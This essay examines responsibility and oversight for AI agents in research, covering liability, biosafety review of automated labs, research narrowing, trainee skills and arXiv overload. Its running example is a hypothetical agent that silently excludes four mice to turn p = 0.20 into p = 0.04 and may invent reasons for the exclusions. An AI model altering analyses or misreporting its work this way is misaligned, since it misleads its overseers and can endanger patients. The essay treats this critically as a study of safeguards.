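The second premise becomes more plausible as the number of agents grows. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent distributing one task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. A study in a Royal Society journal, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Кто виноват в ошибках ИИ*, supports the fourth premise. It concluded that no current AI system has "responsible autonomy". The study examined two AI safety incidents from 2026 and found that people had set the systems' goals and rules and could change them. It warned that blaming the machine could let its developers escape responsibility.

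The main reply is that delegating is itself a choice. Someone who hands a task to an agent without adequate checks controls that decision and can understand its risks, even if they can't foresee the particular error. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, makes a related argument in a paper described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. He holds that people can still be responsible for known kinds of failure even if they can't predict every output.

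This reply is convincing in the mouse study. The laboratory treated 20 mice and the agent analysed 16, so a scientist who compared the two numbers would have found the problem in a minute. The scientist could also have told the agent not to exclude anything without permission. The scientist therefore had control but failed to use it, which the second premise mistakes for a lack of control.

The reply is weaker if the error is harder to find. Suppose the agent had recorded that the four mice died before treatment, and the scientist read the log, reran the code and found that everything matched. The scientist could have found the mistake only by checking the animal-care records. The scientist made reasonable checks, so the decision to delegate no longer looks careless. If the developer knew that its agent sometimes invented reasons for exclusions, the developer bears much of the blame instead.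 If this was a new kind of failure, there may be no one to blame.

Such cases exist, but they don't show that AI-guided research leaves nobody responsible. They also happen without AI, as when a supplier ships a mislabelled chemical and a careful laboratory publishes a false result. Somebody still has to correct the paper and warn the hospital, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

It is difficult to decide how much checking is adequate. It can't mean redoing everything, because verifying a long AI-written report can take days. A reasonable standard would probably depend on how much work a check takes and how much harm it could prevent. Counting the mice in a study before a patient trial easily meets that standard, because it takes little work and could prevent harm to patients.

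### Dividing the duties

Hilbert traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and its care after release. His proposal is useful because the layers involve different people, though it isn't law. A developer who rewarded an agent for producing significant results would have contributed to the missing mice at the first layer. A university that gave the agent access to raw data without safeguards would have contributed at the third.

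Developers' legal liability is much less settled than their moral responsibility. Courts can apply existing law on defective products and negligence, but this is hard when several companies and users have shaped the same system. Contracts may also shift the cost to customers. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 warns that vendors may seek indemnification from liability, and advises customers to negotiate. A university that signs such a contract without reading it could have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have fixed.

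Organisations often haven't decided who is responsible for AI errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders about serious AI errors. About a quarter blamed the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Only about 10% named the vendor. The respondents weren't scientists, but a laboratory could easily have the same disagreement over whether the scientist, the head of department or the university's research office is responsible.

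No single rule sets out all the duties in the mouse study. The following division gives each party the tasks that it is best placed to do:

| Party | Before publication | After the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Check the exclusions and the main result; disclose which decisions the agent made | Correct or retract the paper; warn the hospital immediately |
| University | Approve tools, train staff and store the agent's logs | Investigate; check other papers that relied on the same agent |
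| Developer | Test for unreported exclusions; make them visible by default; publish known failures | Fix the fault and warn other users |
| Journal | Ask for data, code and the number of exclusions | Publish a prompt and prominent correction |
| Funder | State which uses of AI scientists must report; pay for time spent checking | Refer suspected misconduct; consider funding a replication |

The hospital also has duties to its patients. One mouse study is weak evidence for a trial, even of a familiar drug, and the hospital could have asked for a replication first.

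### Reviewing the physical experiment

An agent that designs physical experiments can also create hazards in the laboratory. The usual safety and ethics reviews still apply, because they depend on the materials, the subjects and the funding, not on who or what designed the experiment. In the United States, their coverage of private laboratories varies widely.

| US review or rule | What it covers | Does it reach privately funded laboratories? |
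|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee under the NIH Guidelines | Recombinant and synthetic DNA or RNA | Only if the institution gets NIH support for such work; others may comply voluntarily |
| Select agent regulations | Listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | Yes |
| Ethics review of human research | Federally funded studies and trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates | Yes for the regulated trials; otherwise not always |
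| Animal research review | Federally funded work with vertebrates, plus species under the Animal Welfare Act | Partly; the Act excludes laboratory-bred mice and rats |
| Workplace rules on laboratory chemicals | Employees' exposure to hazardous chemicals | Yes, but no outside committee approves each experiment |

The biggest gap is in biosafety review of ordinary genetic engineering, where federal rules may not require a company without NIH funding to consult a committee. Local rules sometimes fill this gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to many biotechnology companies, requires permits for recombinant DNA work regardless of who funds it. European Union law on contained work with genetically modified microbes also applies to private laboratories.

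Even where a committee must review the work, its procedures don't fit closed loops well. A committee normally approves a scientist's written plan, but a self-driving laboratory may choose its next experiment overnight. The committee could instead approve a set of limits in advance, such as permitted organisms, genes, chemicals and quantities. Ordinary software could then block anything outside those limits until a person has reviewed it. Ginkgo already used fixed rules like this to reject GPT-5's unworkable recipes, so the method is practical. Safety limits would have to be stricter than Ginkgo's rules, because an error could injure someone rather than just waste a plate.

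The same limits would also reduce the risk that someone deliberately misuses an automated laboratory. A harmful project could look harmless if reviewers saw only one step at a time, so they need to consider what the steps could achieve together. Controlling who can submit work and order materials also matters.

Ethics review would not have caught the missing mice. A committee reviewing the hospital's trial weighs the risks to patients against the expected benefits, but it usually takes a published result at face value. If the paper exaggerates the benefit, the committee can follow its procedures correctly and still approve a trial it should have rejected.

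Companies say little publicly about how they oversee such laboratories. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area where Claude will control robots, with some of the work going to outside partners. Deutscher says the lab's research projects are unclear and doesn't mention a biosafety committee. The omission is weak evidence about what reviews take place, since news stories rarely cover them. The work Anthropic has described doesn't sound especially dangerous. To follow up the disputed enzyme finding, its scientists put a stretch of viral DNA into *E. coli*, and the NIH Guidelines exempt many experiments of this kind in standard laboratory strains.

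Still, a company could reassure outsiders without revealing trade secrets. It could say which committee reviews its work, which organisms it won't work with and which actions an agent can't take without a person's approval. It could also say who reviews the safety of work it contracts out.

### Four proposals

One proposal is to make a named person responsible for each important decision. *Ensure accountability*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers, tells researchers to record which decisions were theirs and which outputs came from AI, and to correct the record if they later find an AI-assisted error. Naming someone would make it easier to find out who should have checked the mice. But it wouldn't give that person the time or skill to check, and an institution could use the name mainly to protect itself. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple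 zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Mandatory logs would let that person check what the agent did. They would show that the agent excluded four mice, and an investigator could use them to distinguish honest error from indifference. But a log alone would not prevent the false paper, and a scientist with an hour to read it may not find one exclusion among thousands of entries. A rule requiring logs would therefore work better if it also required a short summary of the choices that changed the result.

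Approval points would have been the most effective safeguard in the mouse study. Before dropping any data, the agent would have had to stop and show the scientist both results, p = 0.20 with all the mice and p = 0.04 with four excluded. A scientist who then approved the exclusion could hardly claim not to have known how it changed the result. Too many approval points would train people to click "yes" without reading, so it would be sensible to limit them to excluding data, choosing the main outcome, making claims that patients might depend on, and going outside the approved safety limits.

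Incident reporting would come too late for the first patients, but it could protect later ones. If 30 laboratories each catch the same agent dropping data once, each may treat it as a minor annoyance. Collected by a developer or in a shared register, the 30 reports would reveal a pattern. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and get some protection from penalties. Laboratories would probably need similar protection, because a scientist who expects a misconduct inquiry has a strong reason to correct the analysis and tell nobody.

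## What does AI guidance do to the questions science asks and the skills scientists keep?

A laboratory can check its AI system's work carefully and still end up studying the same question as fifty other laboratories that use the same software. Nobody in any one laboratory would notice a problem, so researchers have to compare very large numbers of papers to find effects like this.

### More papers, narrower topics

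*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest such comparison. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify about 311,000 papers (0.75%) that used AI as a research tool. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a test sample.

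Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, the team turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers from each field and calculated:

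knowledge extent = distance from the centre of the batch to its farthest paper

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single outlying paper can change this measure a lot, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which depends on how evenly the papers are spread out.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it doesn't by itself show that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, as the paper's abstract says. Even if AI papers cluster together, science as a whole has become narrower only if scientists left other topics to join the cluster. Some of the clustering may also come from vocabulary, since two abstracts that both mention neural networks will probably look more alike even if one is about skin cancer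 and the other about asteroids.

Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which many researchers follow one popular paper without building on each other's work.

The career benefits are even harder to attribute to AI. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only from the papers those users wrote, so prolific scientists were probably more likely to count as users. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of having written at least one that did, compared with 3% for a scientist with three. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but well-funded or ambitious people may still be quicker to adopt new tools. The team acknowledges that it can't fully establish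 whether AI caused the benefits.

Most of the AI in these papers was also of an older kind. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data a scientist has already chosen to study but don't suggest what to study next. The data end in early 2025, before FutureHouse announced Robin. Early results for language models were consistent with the pattern for older methods, but the team calls this part of the analysis preliminary.

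### The pull of plentiful data

Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why AI use is concentrated in some topics. Funding priority and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference, but the amount of available data mattered a great deal. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce, will be neglected. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a separate analysis of publications, gives this concern some support. It found AI-supported research confined to a few topics with strong ties to computer science and conventional statistics.

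Closed-loop experimentation will probably favour questions that can be answered with quick measurements. GPT-5 could learn from tens of thousands of protein recipes in six months because the robots could quickly measure a green glow. A study of ageing in mice might take two years to produce one result. A laboratory that has paid for a robot also has a reason to choose questions that keep it in use.

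AI tools can also push research toward subjects that were previously harder to study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists predicted structures for proteins whose structures had not been determined experimentally. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but that early-stage drug development had not risen with it.

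The two findings are consistent if data availability is the main cause. A tool that needs existing data draws scientists to topics that already have plenty, whereas AlphaFold supplied data that the neglected proteins lacked. Hao and colleagues similarly recommend AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data.

Career incentives are probably part of the explanation too. A scientist who needs three papers before the next grant application already has good reason to pick a safe question with a public dataset, and with AI that choice produces papers faster. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* criticises funders and companies for treating AI as a way to speed science up without asking what is slowing it down.

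### Do AI systems suggest the same ideas?

Language models could narrow research in a second way, by giving many laboratories the same advice. Suppose 100 malaria laboratories each choose one of 50 plausible targets. If they choose independently and at random, they will cover about 43 targets. If 80 follow a model that always recommends the same three, and the other 20 still choose at random, all 100 will cover only about 19.

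This might be fine if those three targets are the best. Some overlap is also useful, because it gives findings a chance of independent replication. But about 27 laboratories would be working on each favoured target, and 31 targets would get no attention.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested whether AI-generated ideas cluster. They used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in different fields. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area, and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. They also matched future human research less well. Together, these results suggest that the agents mostly stayed near their starting literature, although the weaker match with future research could, on its own, have been a sign of originality.

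The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since the human papers came from thousands of people who could respond to new discoveries. Published papers have also gone through a selection process that raw ideas have not.

The results are more encouraging for a more open-ended task, inventing products under $50 for college students. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, giving the models different personas and using agents designed to explore widely each increased diversity, and could bring it almost to the human level. There are far more possible products of this kind than plausible explanations for a drug's effect, so the same techniques may achieve less in a laboratory.

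Part of the problem is how research systems check for novelty. Ding and colleagues point out that the usual filter rejects ideas that resemble published work, but not ideas that resemble the system's other proposals. A thousand laboratories could therefore each receive the same "novel" hypothesis. Detecting this duplication requires measuring the whole set of accepted ideas, which no single laboratory can see.

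AI systems also seem to rarely propose that something has no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of abstracts without a null claim rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where AI use is more common. Other things changed after 2022, so the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible. If it was, scientists are losing some of the reports that would help them avoid unproductive lines of research.

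### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned more broadly in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without noticing that they understand less. This could happen even with accurate tools, because the problem comes from how much scientists trust them.

They describe three illusions. In the first, scientists mistake an AI system's ability to predict or explain something for their own understanding of it. The malaria team might feel that they know why a drug works because the agent has written a fluent paragraph about it. In the second, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. A ranking of all 1,600 drugs in a collection feels exhaustive, but it leaves out approaches other than drugs, such as mosquito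 nets. The third is an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists treat the system as neutral, although its output reflects the viewpoints in its training data and its developers' choices. If most of a field adopts the same tools, there may be nobody left with a different approach to notice what is missing.

The best reply is that scientists have always depended on knowledge they don't personally have. Few biologists could explain how the software in a DNA sequencer corrects its errors, but they can rely on it because specialists understand it and laboratories test it against samples with known sequences. On this view, one scientist's ignorance does little harm as long as others in the scientific community have the understanding. For example, hardly any AlphaFold users could say how it reaches a particular prediction, yet it led them towards less familiar proteins.

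This is convincing for tools with a narrow job and a clear test, but much less so for a system that chooses the hypothesis, because testing it on known samples can't show whether it missed a better question. Messeri and Crockett's argument is also mainly conceptual. It draws on psychological research into how people overestimate their own knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often working scientists fall for these illusions.

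### Skills that papers leave out

When *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026, it also ran an editorial that Nature Asia lists as "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". One main reason to think AI systems still need human scientists is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* acknowledges that base models know much of what is in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that lets a scientist get a cell line to grow. One remedy it describes is for users to write detailed "skills" tailored to their own laboratory. Anthropic's 16,000-word prompt on protein design shows that some craft can be written down. But somebody has to acquire it first, and an expert may not know which habits are worth mentioning.

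The sociologist Harry Collins goes further in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He recalls BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON worked from data that already fitted the laws, so it never had to separate data from noise. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in such closed settings, and he counts protein folding as one. But he argues that frontier science also requires a community that can agree on what counts as data and invent language for unforeseen problems.

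That describes well what went wrong at the A-Lab, where the software misinterpreted its X-ray patterns, but it seems too strong as a claim about a permanent limit. Agents already collect their own measurements and sometimes flag them as suspect, as GPT-5 did when copies of the same recipe gave different results. In that case, Ginkgo's staff still had to find the faulty solutions by hand.

### What trainees learn

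Scientists usually learn this craft as juniors, by doing routine work for someone senior. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that apprenticeship also teaches them what deserves a second look, such as an instrument behaving oddly or an unusual specimen. If agents take over the routine work, a laboratory may save time now but have fewer people in ten years who can tell when an agent is wrong.

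Research teams that use AI may already include fewer junior scientists. Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior scientists on AI papers, compared with 2.89 on others, a difference of 31%. The number of established scientists was only 11% lower. This could simply mean that computational projects need fewer people. Junior scientists who used AI were also more likely to go on to lead projects.

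Trainees who lead projects earlier may still be unable to check the results, though the evidence on this is mostly indirect. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin in which dependence on AI coding assistants reduced conceptual understanding. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT improved university students' performance on a writing task without a matching gain in knowledge. Both results are reasons to doubt that a trainee who produces good output has learned the skill, though neither shows that a biologist who trains with agents will fail to spot a contaminated culture.

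How trainees use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that students who question an AI system's output still do the difficult thinking they learn from, while students who copy it do not. It adds that copying is the rational choice for a doctoral student who is short of time and has no guidance from their institution.

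*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of a project without AI until they can perform and assess them independently. It also recommends that institutions reward supervisors for mentoring, even if they publish less as a result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students run experiments by hand even when a model has already predicted the outcome. There is a precedent for this in schools, which still teach arithmetic despite calculators. But this training takes time and materials, and a supervisor competing with a fully automated laboratory will be tempted to skip it.

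### Forty thousand papers a month

The experts who train junior scientists also have to review other researchers' papers, and there are now many more papers to review. The clearest figures come from arXiv, a server where researchers, especially physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, post papers before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

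Volunteers screen the submissions. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts their number between 150 and 300, or an average of roughly 135 to 270 papers each in September. They only decide whether a paper belongs on the server. Properly checking one long AI-written report can take days.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its procedures. The Insider (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

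Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little evidence that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen even faster without it. But the cap applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns uploading. It also wouldn't limit growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

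Some of the increase reflects interest in AI as a subject rather than the use of AI tools. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to the other sections doubled. SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, received so many papers about AI that it stopped accepting most of them for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy.

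Journals and conferences face the same pressure, and their review is slower and more demanding. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes a simulation of rising AI-driven submissions. In it, early adopters gain an advantage, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior faculty at less prestigious institutions lose the most.
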